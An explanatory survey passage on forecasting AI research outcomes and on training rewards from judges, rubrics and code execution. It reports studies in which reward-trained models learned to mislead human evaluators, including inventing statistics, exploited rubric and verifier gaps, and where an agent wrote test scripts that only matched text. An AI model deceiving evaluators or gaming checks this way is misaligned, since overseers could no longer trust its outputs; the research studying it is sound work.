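R² is the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for. It is 1 if all the points lie on the line and 0 if the forecasts have no linear relation to the outcomes. The slope measures how large the forecasts are relative to the real changes. When an idea improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had typically forecast about 1.2σ and Kimi K3 about 0.5σ. All five models underestimated large effects in this way.

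That isn't a reason to scale their forecasts up. Any imperfect forecaster will tend to miss part of the largest effects, because some of what made them large was unpredictable. How much to trust a forecast depends on the slope of the line from forecast to outcome, which is R² divided by the first slope, or 0.49/0.61 ≈ 0.80 for Opus 5.5. Each extra 1σ in its forecast went with about 0.8σ more in the outcome, so its forecasts were, if anything, a little too extreme.

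Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5 reached an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments but only 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. One of its best forecasts was in a contest to predict which requests for a free pizza succeed. The idea was to add a column with the giver's username, if known, which presumably reveals whether anyone gave a pizza. Opus 5.5 forecast a gain of 2.96σ and the actual gain was 2.75σ, while Kimi K3 forecast a loss. On the dog-breed task, Opus 5.5 expected a stronger penalty on large model weights to lower the score by 1.29σ, but it rose by 1.00σ.

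The choice of executor seldom explains such misses. In a separate test, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each carried out the same 66 ideas, and their results were within 0.25σ of each other on 58 of them. Random variation between runs may explain more of the misses, because Bansal and colleagues ran each idea in the main study only once. Even a perfect forecaster might therefore not reach an R² of 1.

The experiments were also small, with each run limited to 15 minutes, and half of the ideas were meant to fail. Telling those ideas apart from attempted improvements is probably easier than ranking serious attempts at improvement, so the R² may be lower in ordinary research.

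### What is the top-ranked idea worth?

Bansal and colleagues give a rule for using R² to estimate how good an idea a forecaster will pick from a long list. Under a simple model, the forecaster's top-ranked idea achieves on average √R² of the best idea's gain, with both gains measured from the average idea.

In this model, forecasts and outcomes follow a joint normal (bell-curve) distribution with a positive correlation r. With one forecaster and one outcome, R² = r², so r = √R². An idea whose forecast is z standard deviations above the average forecast has an expected outcome r × z standard deviations above the average outcome. In a list of n ideas, the highest forecast is on average m standard deviations above the mean, where m is the expected value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. The idea with the highest forecast therefore has an expected outcome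 r × m standard deviations above average, and the idea with the best outcome is expected to be m above. The ratio of the first to the second is r, or √R², however long the list is.

Opus 5.5's top choice yields about 70% of the best idea's gain (√0.49 = 0.70), and Kimi K3's yields about 36% (√0.13 ≈ 0.36). With ten ideas, m is about 1.54, so the best idea would be 1.54σ above the average one, Opus 5.5's choice 1.08σ above, and Kimi K3's 0.55σ above. A random choice would be no better than average.

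These gains are measured from the average idea, so when most ideas are bad, a forecaster may choose much better than average and still barely improve the score. If the average idea lowers the score by 1σ, the best of the ten raises it by 0.54σ. Opus 5.5's choice is 70% of the way from the average to the best but raises the score by only 0.08σ, and Kimi K3's choice lowers it by 0.45σ.

Real outcomes also depart from the model's assumptions, since most of the changes in the study were close to zero and a few were very large. The R² of 0.49 was calculated across eight tasks, but a researcher usually chooses among ideas for one task, where the forecaster may do much better or worse. The rule's percentages are therefore rough, and it is best used for comparing forecasters.

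### Forecasters trained on past results

The models in that study had no special training for forecasting. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas from published papers and let it search for related work. For each pair, the system predicted which idea performed better on most of the paper's benchmarks. It was right on 77% of 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. Without this training, GPT-4.1 and the other models of that time did about as well as guessing.

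Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts to judge 45 of the harder pairs, all about language processing. Five experts judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, while the system was right on 64.4%. Individual experts still agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic raises the human score to 60.0%, but this overstates the experts' accuracy because they were selected by their results on the same pairs. The system's lead over these best experts is only two of the 45 pairs.

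A harder test used unpublished ideas from the study in which researchers carried out AI and human proposals. The system predicted whether each idea would beat an existing method and was right on 21 of 33 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Always predicting that the existing method would win could also beat random guessing if most of the new ideas failed. The result is therefore weak evidence that the system can forecast new work.

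Smaller models can learn the task too. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks. A trained model with 8 billion parameters was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a 2025 model without the training. A pair counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea in both orders of presentation. Guessing independently each time would score 25%.

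The similar figures of 77% and 77.1% come from different kinds of test. Mule and colleagues drew their training and test ideas from the same years, so their main test did not involve predicting future research. On newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry, the same trained model was right on only 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5 at 46.0%. Versions that also learned to give reasons did slightly better, up to 49.1%, but the best of them often relied on superficial arguments, such as that one idea was more recent, even when the descriptions contained no dates.

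### Which failures are visible in the text?

*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to predict everything a machine-learning program would print, including its error messages and final score. The training data came from 497,056 programs that AI agents had written and run on 17 contest tasks. On 1,700 new programs for the same tasks, another model judged that 77.9% of the predictions matched the real output. The best model without this training, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 41.1%.

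The results differ widely by what actually happened. This table gives the share of programs for which each model predicted the right kind of outcome:

| What happened | MLE-World | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 100.0% | 66.5% |
| Undefined name | 98.3% | 90.4% |
| Finished without an error | 95.6% | 59.6% |
| Invalid value | 78.3% | 53.0% |
| Ran out of time or was interrupted | 61.7% | 21.0% |
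| Position outside a list or table | 50.0% | 46.2% |

Syntax errors are visible in the program's text, and undefined names nearly always are too. Predicting syntax errors has little practical value, since parsing already catches them. Predicting a timeout requires estimating the running time from the amount of data, the size of the model being trained and the number of passes over the data. An index error often depends on the exact dimensions of the data at that point in the program. The figure for index errors is less certain than the others, because only 26 of the test programs failed that way.

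Forecasts of the final score were within 5% of the real value 78.1% of the time, but a much simpler method, using the median score of earlier programs at the same stage of the same task, was that close 55.2% of the time. Familiarity with the task also explains part of the model's success at predicting output. On three tasks outside its training data, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, which was still higher than DeepSeek's 42.1%.

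### Choosing what to run first

A forecast with these error rates can still save a lot of work. Ko and colleagues gave MLE-World to an agent that writes several candidate programs at each step. The agent chose one by comparing their predicted outputs, and ran it only if MLE-World's confidence in the predicted kind of outcome was low or the predicted score would be a new best. It skipped programs that MLE-World predicted would time out.

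This saved 30% to 40% of the execution time compared with running every chosen program, across five ways of choosing. The agent's average standing on the contest leaderboards changed by between −0.9 and +4.7 percentile points, mostly within the range of chance. In a separate test with one of the five ways of choosing, using confidence to decide what to skip took 19% less execution time than skipping at random, with similar final results. The savings don't account for the time spent on the roughly 500,000 earlier runs that produced the training data, so the approach makes most sense for someone who already has such records.

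The agent still ran every program whose predicted score was a new best, because a forecast cannot establish that a program works. It chose its final submission by the scores from real runs. Selecting by forecast alone would also favour programs whose scores the model had overestimated.

Errors in the other direction are harder to notice, because nobody runs the ideas the forecaster ranks last. Ko and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by giving extra credit to candidates with uncertain outcomes. In a test of this change alone, the agent's average standing was the 45.4th percentile with the extra credit and the 38.6th without it. The extra credit helps only when the forecaster rates its prediction as uncertain. A researcher who relied on Opus 5.5's ranking in the dog-breed contest would have put the stronger penalty near the bottom of the list and probably never learned that it worked.

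## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for how its answer reads?

A reader's error rate applies only to the kind of descriptions it was measured on. Once the reader's verdict becomes a training reward, the model writes more of whatever the reader approves, so the descriptions change. A reader that cannot see whether a procedure works has to rely on signs in the text, such as detail, confidence or the presence of expected steps. Training then favours those signs, whether or not the procedure works.

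Suppose 40% of a model's procedures work, and the judge passes 90% of the working ones and 30% of the faulty ones. The judge passes 54% overall. The model could raise this to 72% by making 70% of its procedures work. It could also reach 72% without making any more of them work, by writing the faulty ones so convincingly that the judge passes 60% of them. The judge's reward is the same in both cases, but a sound execution check would reward only the increase in working procedures.

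Which of these happens depends on how reliably the signs the judge looks for indicate that a procedure works, and on whether those signs are easier for the model to produce than a working procedure.

### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on people, using small models that are long out of date. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to earn human approval. Usually a second model, the reward model, learns to imitate people's ratings and supplies the reward.

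In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it solved programming problems, and a solution counted as correct if it passed every test (34 per problem on average). Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program.

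| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The false acceptance figures cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they show that its wrong answers became more convincing. On a question about open-access publishing, for example, the trained model invented economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

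In the programming experiment, the reward came from running each program on the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests of their own. The evaluators could run the programs as well as read them. Training produced tangled programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones, so the result reflects the weakness of checking programs with a few easy tests as well as the weakness of human readers.

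As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards based on the correct answer for reading and on all the tests for programming. Correctness rose, and false acceptance increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that those flaws were mostly bugs. The training code for the reading task cut each story to about 480 tokens (word fragments), though the average passage had about 5,000. In their check, GPT-4o judged that 86% to 89% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right.

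Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose during training instead of falling, from 49% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. When they kept the new model and prompts but withheld most of the story again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore does not fully explain the original decline. The newer model or the new prompts must also have mattered, but the experiment did not separate their effects.

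Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They added that truncation is common in training software, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues objected that the original paper did not mention these choices. They also found that the programming setup cut off about a third of the problem statements, but they did not rerun that experiment.

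People accepted more wrong answers after training, and that finding still stands because the critics did not repeat the human measurements. The claim that ordinary feedback training has this effect is much weaker, because most developers would try to show the reward model the text it is supposed to judge. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how far this study shows models doing so.

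The flawed setup is a fair test of training with judges that can't see whether an answer is right, and that training made answers more persuasive without making them more accurate. Similar training with the story available produced better answers. About 28% of the repaired model's answers were still wrong, and nobody has measured whether those also became more convincing.

### Rubrics extracted from research papers

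Much of science has no executor that is both safe and fast. A medical trial can take years, no simulator reproduces a patient well enough to replace it, and a model early in training would propose many plans too flawed to try on anyone. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, therefore train a planner the way an advisor trains a student, by criticising plans before anyone carries them out. Their method has five steps:

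1. A language model reads a published paper and extracts up to three research goals. For each goal it writes a 15-item rubric and a reference solution, both based on the paper.
2. A second model cuts each rubric to its ten best items and keeps the best goal from each paper. This produced 6,872 training goals in machine learning.
3. The planner, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, sees only the goal and writes eight plans for it.
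4. A frozen copy of the same model grades each plan with the rubric and reference solution in view. For every rubric item, it lists which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violates. The guidelines require, among other things, specific detail, a justified rationale and no needless cost. An item counts as satisfied only if the list is empty.
5. The reward for each plan is the share of satisfied items.

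One goal was to design a system that improves the documentation that language models use to operate software tools. Some rubric items repeated requirements from the goal, such as full automation. Others came from the paper's solution, such as a rule for when to stop revising a document.

In early experiments, the plans became much longer during training. A longer plan is more likely to touch on each rubric item, and AI judges tend to favour length anyway. Goel and colleagues therefore limited the final plan to 750 words, but not the model's preliminary reasoning. A plan that exceeds the limit loses a full point, so one that satisfies all ten items in 800 words scores 0, while one that satisfies eight in 700 words scores 0.8.

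For each of 100 goals, three machine-learning experts from a group of 25 compared a plan the model wrote before training with one it wrote after, with 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave it an average score of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the earlier plan. They also rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan.

These results are a good argument for rubrics. The grader has information that the planner lacks, so a model can grade plans better than it can write them. The rubrics also draw on finished research, so they include some of what other people learned by running experiments. But a different plan that would also work may lose marks for not resembling the published one.

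In 73.4% of comparisons, the experts thought the trained model's plan would lead to better research outcomes, but nobody carried out the plans. The experts were predicting outcomes from descriptions, and such predictions were a poor guide to results when researchers carried out the 43 proposals.

The experts' ratings were also less favourable on practical criteria. They found the trained model's plan clearer to execute in only 43.7% of comparisons and more feasible in 36.4%. The grader may have caused this. Its scores for cost-efficiency rose during training, while those from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, fell. The two graders' overall scores also began to diverge after about 120 training steps, and later plans contained more superfluous detail. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100, which they could choose because they had a stronger grader for comparison. A developer training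 the strongest available model would not have one.

### What the rubric leaves out

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate mistakes in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric itself. They trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong judge supplying the reward. Three leading models from different companies then regraded the answers.

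At regular intervals, the team took the rubric items that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of that credit all three stronger judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it did not rise, staying between 15% and 28%. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part requirement.

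Part of the problem remained even with a better judge. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or leaving out something harmful. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the weights. A word limit like the one for research plans would help with length, but a short plan can still contain a false claim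 that no rubric item covers.

Other groups are trying to repair the rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes fixing their defects before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some criteria at random at each training step, so that the list the model optimises against keeps changing.

### Comparing the reward with a computed truth

A stronger judge may share a weaker judge's blind spots, so it can't fully measure how far a reward has drifted from the truth. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by planting known biases in a judge, so they can identify when a model starts to exploit those biases. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) chose a task where a program can compute the true score of every answer.

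The task is to explain decisions made by access-control rules, which allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. A program can check all 124,416 possible combinations of feature values to find every minimal reason for a decision. A minimal reason is a set of features whose values settle the decision regardless of the other features, and would no longer settle it if any feature were removed from the set.

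The true score combines precision, the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, with recall, the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites (using whichever reason it covers best). The formula is

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

with deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision. Suppose three features settle a decision and form its only minimal reason. An explanation that cites just those three scores 1. An explanation that cites them along with five irrelevant ones has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/8, and scores about 0.55.

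The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on the exact score and on several imperfect versions of it. The true score was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

| Reward during training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.692 |
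| Whether the stated decision is right | 0.714 |
| Exact score, with each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Score from rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Score with a language model identifying the cited features | 0.865 |

When the reward depended only on whether the cited features settled the decision, the model learned to cite more of them. The reward did not penalize irrelevant features, and a long enough list nearly always includes the ones that matter. In one run, the reward reached 0.940 on new cases while the true score fell to 0.667. The explanations did not get longer, so a word limit would not have prevented this.

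Rewarding only the decision failed in another way. The model almost always stated the right decision, so every answer in a group earned the same reward and no answer was reinforced over another. This happened in 137 of the 150 steps. Although the decision was checked correctly, the model learned almost nothing about giving the right reasons.

A reward can also be inaccurate and still train the model well. Training compares answers with each other, so a check that scores them all too low can still work if it ranks them correctly. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore propose measuring a check's selection error before training. This is the probability that it scores the worse of two answers higher, with ties counting as half. The error was 0.504 for the decision-only check, which is about chance, and 0.208 for the check on whether the cited features settle the decision. It was 0.090 for the language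 model in a similar test.

The language model's good result is evidence against distrusting all AI judges, but it comes from a single run on a narrow task. The model only had to recognise which features an explanation cited, and the program did the rest. That is much easier than deciding from a protocol whether an experiment will work.

Across the imperfect checks, the loss in true score compared with exact training roughly followed

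damage ≈ β × s × u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps in which the answers earned different rewards. The constant β was 1.81 for checks that scored answers too high on average and 0.77 for checks that scored them too low. The likely reason is that a check that is too generous often rewards something the model can easily do more of, such as citing extra features. A check that is too harsh mostly wastes good answers.

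When the researchers repeated the experiment with other software and models, the effect had the same direction but the constants changed. Rewarding explanations whose features settle the decision lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, clearly in seven. The drops ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original experiment. Five attempts to explain the smaller effect failed. The evidence therefore supports testing how a check ranks answers before using it as a reward, but not predicting the exact damage.

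### Rewarding the structure of a laboratory protocol

One way to grade the text of a laboratory protocol without relying on a judge's impression is to compare it, step by step, with a published protocol. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Thoth this way in *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism*, using data from about 12,000 protocols in 27 areas of biology.

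Thoth writes each step twice, once as a record of the action, objects and conditions, and once as an ordinary sentence. A protocol earns nothing if the two versions don't match. Otherwise a program computes

reward = step-count score × (order score + detail score)

The step-count score is 1 if the protocol has as many steps as the reference. It falls as the difference grows, and falls further if the steps are wordy. The order score is 1 if the actions follow the reference order, allowing for omitted or added steps, and 0 otherwise. The detail score measures how well the objects and conditions match those in the reference, in steps with the same action.

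In one reference protocol, the actions are harvest, lyse (break open the cells), centrifuge and quantify. If the model leaves out the centrifuge step, it still gets the full order score, and its step-count score is cos(45°), or about 0.71. If it centrifuges before lysing the cells, its order score is 0. A protocol with six steps gets a step-count score of 0 and therefore no reward, even if the two extra steps are harmless or useful.

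Fluent writing can't raise this reward, and padding lowers it. Training had a large effect on structure. Thoth matched the reference's number of steps in 53.0% of test cases and its exact sequence of actions in 25.5%, compared with 24.3% and 11.2% for the Qwen model it started from. The best results among the other models, all from 2025 or earlier, were 47.5% and 24.0%.

But these measures come from the same scoring scheme as the reward, so training on that reward should improve them. Sun and colleagues also trained a version on ordinary text-similarity measures, including BLEU. It scored higher than Thoth on BLEU (45.5 against 43.6) but matched the number of steps in only 44.5% of cases. Each model did best on what its reward measured. The team evaluated both by comparing texts, without carrying out the protocols.

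Resemblance to a published protocol is still some evidence that a new one will work, especially if the published one has worked for other people. But the reward gives little weight to details that can determine whether the protocol works. In one task, the model must scale down a gel recipe from 5 ml to 1 ml. The smaller gel needs 0.5 µl of TEMED, a chemical that makes the gel set faster. GPT-4o's answer used 5 µl, ten times the correct amount.

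Suppose a protocol matches the four-step reference except for that mistake. A perfect protocol scores 1 for order and 1.5 for detail, with conditions contributing at most 0.5 of the detail score. The detail score is an average over the four steps, so getting one step's conditions completely wrong lowers the total by at most 0.5/4 = 0.125 out of 2.5. The protocol still gets at least 95% of the reward, even though the gel could set before the tissue is in place.

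## How does running code become a grade and a training reward?

Thoth's reward could miss a tenfold error in a gel recipe because nobody carried out the protocol. A computer can run most programs in seconds or minutes, so developers can reward a coding model for what its programs do. But training takes a very large number of graded attempts, and every task needs a working environment and a way to check the result. Public code repositories supply most of the material.

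### Turning a merged change into a task

Programmers usually propose a change to a shared project as a pull request. Many link to an issue, a written report of a bug or missing feature, and contain both a repair and tests for it. Once the project's maintainers merge the change, it can be made into an execution check in which the issue describes the task, the repair is a reference solution, and the tests measure the result.

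*The Verification Horizon* outlines how the Qwen team converts pull requests into training tasks, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, give the details. Suppose a calendar library crashed on 29 February and its maintainers have merged a repair. The conversion works like this:

1. A language model splits the change into a fix patch, which edits the library, and a test patch, which adds the tests. The pipeline discards changes that have no tests.
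2. The pipeline restores the library to its state before the repair, inside a container (an isolated environment with the other software that the library needs).
3. An AI agent applies the test patch and writes a script that runs the tests and reports a pass or a fail. If the tests are hard to start on their own, the agent may write new ones.
4. The pipeline runs the script on the old library, where it must fail, and again with the fix patch added, where it must pass. If either run goes wrong, the agent sees the result and revises the script.
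5. During training, the model reads the issue and writes its own patch for the old library. The pipeline runs the script on the patched library, and the pass or fail is the reward.

Letting the agent revise its scripts raised the success rate of step 4 from 82.6% to 94% on a set of held-out pull requests.

A script can meet both conditions in step 4 without running the library. In one case, the agent checked a repair by searching the source files for the code that the official fix had added. This distinguishes the old version from the repaired one, but it would also pass a broken patch that contained the expected code and could fail a correct patch written differently. A language model therefore reads each script and rejects any that only match text, so this execution check still relies partly on a judge. On 320 test cases, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a script that told the two versions apart 85.0%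 of the time, but only 77.8% once the text-matching scripts were excluded.

Chen and colleagues began with 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025. About a million were of moderate size, included tests and had a linked issue. The agent built a valid task from 75.9% of the candidates it processed. Adding some pull requests without a linked issue brought the total to 807,693 tasks. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes another pipeline, which produced 100,000 tasks from 6 million pull requests.

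### From passes and failures to a training signal

Training that compares a group of attempts at the same task has to measure how far each one is above or below the group's average. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method, uses a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The size of the advantage determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages the attempt. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) also limits how much a single update can gain by moving the model further.

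If two of eight attempts pass (reward 1) and six fail (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each pass then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would be +2.65 and each failure's would be −0.38, so training reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rarer.

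If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The formula then gives 0/0, and standard implementations set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. The model learns nothing from such a group, or from one in which all eight pass.

This limits what a model can learn from hard tasks. If it solves a task 25% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 10% of groups. At a 5% success rate the figure is 66%, and at 1% it is 92%.

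*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested the extreme case with 190 mathematics problems that a small Qwen model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. When the researchers trained the model on these problems, the advantages vanished. The main remaining influence was a separate term in the training objective that discourages the model from drifting from its original version.

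Attempts in a uniform group still take compute to generate and run. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, draws twelve times as many questions as it needs, runs 16 answers to each, and keeps only questions whose answers earned different rewards. This avoids wasted updates, but the discarded answers still have to be run. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) instead predicts how hard each question will be for the model and skips those that look too easy or too hard before generating any answers. This saves more when execution takes a lot of compute, but the prediction can be wrong.

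A group may also fail every time because the task is faulty. The Qwen team found that low-quality tasks were much more common among those its model never solved than among those it usually solved. Some issues were only a few words long, and some tests checked behaviour unrelated to the issue. Dropping uniform groups removes many such tasks from a given step, but it doesn't help when a faulty test passes some wrong patches.

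### Learning from error messages

A final score gives little information about what went wrong. A programmer would read the error message and try again, and *RLEF* trained models to do this on programming contest problems. The experiments used Llama models from 2024, so the scores are now only of historical interest.

The model had up to three attempts at each problem and saw any error messages from the public tests between attempts. The reward was +1 if the final program passed all the public and private tests, and −1 otherwise. Each response without valid code lowered the reward by a further 0.2. The private tests kept the model from earning the reward by copying the expected outputs from the error messages into its next program.

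RLEF trains a second network to predict the total reward from each point in the exchange, rather than using group averages. The advantage is the actual reward minus that prediction. A successful repair after an unpromising start therefore has a large advantage, even though the model made no other attempts at the problem for comparison.

These are the shares of test problems that the 70-billion-parameter model solved within three attempts:

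| | Three independent attempts | Three attempts with error messages |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| After RLEF | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, the error messages hardly helped, and the model often submitted the same program again. Ordinary training on single attempts raised the score with error messages to 32.9%, so most of the gain required practice at using feedback. To check that the trained model used the content of the messages, the researchers replaced them with messages about an unrelated problem, and the model repaired far fewer programs.

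Recent systems combine several rounds of feedback with group averages. In *AHD Agent* (2026), a small Qwen model designs heuristics, which are quick approximate methods for hard optimisation problems. The model makes eight complete attempts at each prompt, and in each attempt it runs its code and revises it based on the results. Over 500 training steps, its results on validation problems improved in all four areas tested.

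RLEF's gain was much smaller when the model had more attempts. When the 70-billion-parameter model could generate 100 programs per problem and submit ten of them, it improved only from 50.3% to 54.5%. The researchers took this as a sign that reinforcement learning had made its programs less varied. Losing some variety may be acceptable in contest problems if the model is right more often, but research depends more on the occasional unusual idea that works.

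### An executor for research ideas

A computer can also grade an idea written in plain language if an AI system first turns it into code. Carrying out the 43 research proposals took people about 100 hours each, far too long for a training loop. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, therefore built an automated executor with three parts:

- The **implementer** gives a language model the idea and the starting code and asks for ten versions of the necessary changes. If a version doesn't fit the starting code, the model can revise it up to twice. The implementer keeps the first version that fits.
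- The **scheduler** checks what computing resources the experiment needs and waits until they are free.
- The **worker** runs the experiment on graphics processors (GPUs) and saves the measurements. If the code crashes, the idea gets no valid result.

The implementer checks whether the changes fit the code but not whether they carry out the idea faithfully, so the score can be for something other than the proposed idea.

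Si and colleagues tested the executor on two research tasks. The pre-training task was to improve the code that trains a small language model (nanoGPT, with 124 million parameters) from scratch. Each run lasted 25 minutes, and its score was 1/loss, where loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The post-training task was to improve on GRPO, the starting method for teaching an existing 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve math problems. The score was the highest accuracy the model reached on validation problems within a fixed time. The team locked the evaluation code after early versions of the pre-training task produced models that could see the text they were supposed to predict.

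Three models each proposed 50 ideas per task and wrote the code for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a valid result from 84% of its ideas for post-training and 90% for pre-training. When GPT-5 wrote the code for Sonnet's ideas instead, the rates fell to 42% and 78%. The completion rate depends heavily on which model writes the code, so a failed run is weak evidence against an idea. Most failures involved complicated changes or software packages the environment did not support.

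### Searching with the results

Si and colleagues first used the results to guide an evolutionary search, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. In each round, the model generated 50 ideas for post-training or 80 for pre-training, and the executor ran them all. In the next round, the model received ideas that had beaten the starting code and combined their strengths in new variants. It also received a random selection of earlier ideas and had to propose something different. The two methods initially produced equal numbers of ideas, and the share of variants grew over time.

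| | Post-training: accuracy | Pre-training: time to reach the target loss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best idea from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human solution | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

Sonnet found the best post-training method in the second round after the initial batch. It removed two of GRPO's standard components and tuned the settings carefully. Claude Opus 4.5 found the best pre-training method in the ninth round by changing the model's architecture and settings and averaging its weights from different points in training.

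The human solutions come from very different competitions. The best one for post-training came from a student in a Stanford course with the same time limit. Sonnet beat it by only 0.6 percentage points on the validation problems used to choose the winner, and nobody tested Sonnet's method on other data, so it may not be better in general. The human pre-training record comes from a public leaderboard and is more than nine times as fast as Opus's solution.

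Feedback helped the search. With GPT-5 on the pre-training task, 240 ideas written over three rounds produced a better result than 240 ideas written without seeing earlier results. But only Opus kept improving over many rounds, while Sonnet and GPT-5 soon levelled off.

The average idea was often worse than making no change. On the post-training task, each model's new algorithms averaged 44.5% to 46.5% accuracy, against 48.0% for the starting code. An idea's description was a poor guide to its score. Sonnet's proposal to reward answers for being different from others in their group scored 19.2%, although it was similar to a recently published method. Its proposal to simulate a person's "mathematical working memory" sounds less promising but scored 58.0%. Useful changes were also rare in *AutoScientists* (2026), where teams of agents improving a similar training program kept seven of the 74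 changes they tested after the baseline run.

### Why training improved the average idea but not the best

Si and colleagues then used the executor's scores to train Qwen3-30B to write better ideas. They used the group formula, with 256 ideas per group for post-training and 128 for pre-training. An idea whose code failed to run received a reward of 0. Running one pre-training group in parallel took 1,024 GPUs.

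The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on the post-training task, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on the pre-training task. The best reward in each round fluctuated with no clear upward trend on either task.

The pre-training reward gave the model little reason to look for an exceptional idea. The unchanged starting code had a loss of 3.255 and would earn a reward of 1/3.255 ≈ 0.307. The best idea from the evolutionary search had a loss of 3.141 and would earn 0.318. Fixing a crashing idea so that it matches the starting code therefore raises the reward about 27 times as much as improving the starting code to match that best idea.

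The group formula preserves this imbalance. Imagine a group of 128 ideas in which 48 crash, 79 perform the same as the starting code and one performs as well as the best idea from the search. Each idea that crashes gets an advantage of −1.29, each of the 79 gets +0.77 and the best idea gets +0.85. Training would reinforce the best idea only slightly more than each of the 79, and would mostly teach the model to write ideas that run.

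The training objective also matters. It is to maximize the average reward, so a safe idea that works every time can be worth more than a risky one that occasionally does very well. The size of the rewards can't be the whole explanation, because exceptional ideas stood out much more on the post-training task (0.694 against 0.480 for the starting code) and the best reward did not rise there either.

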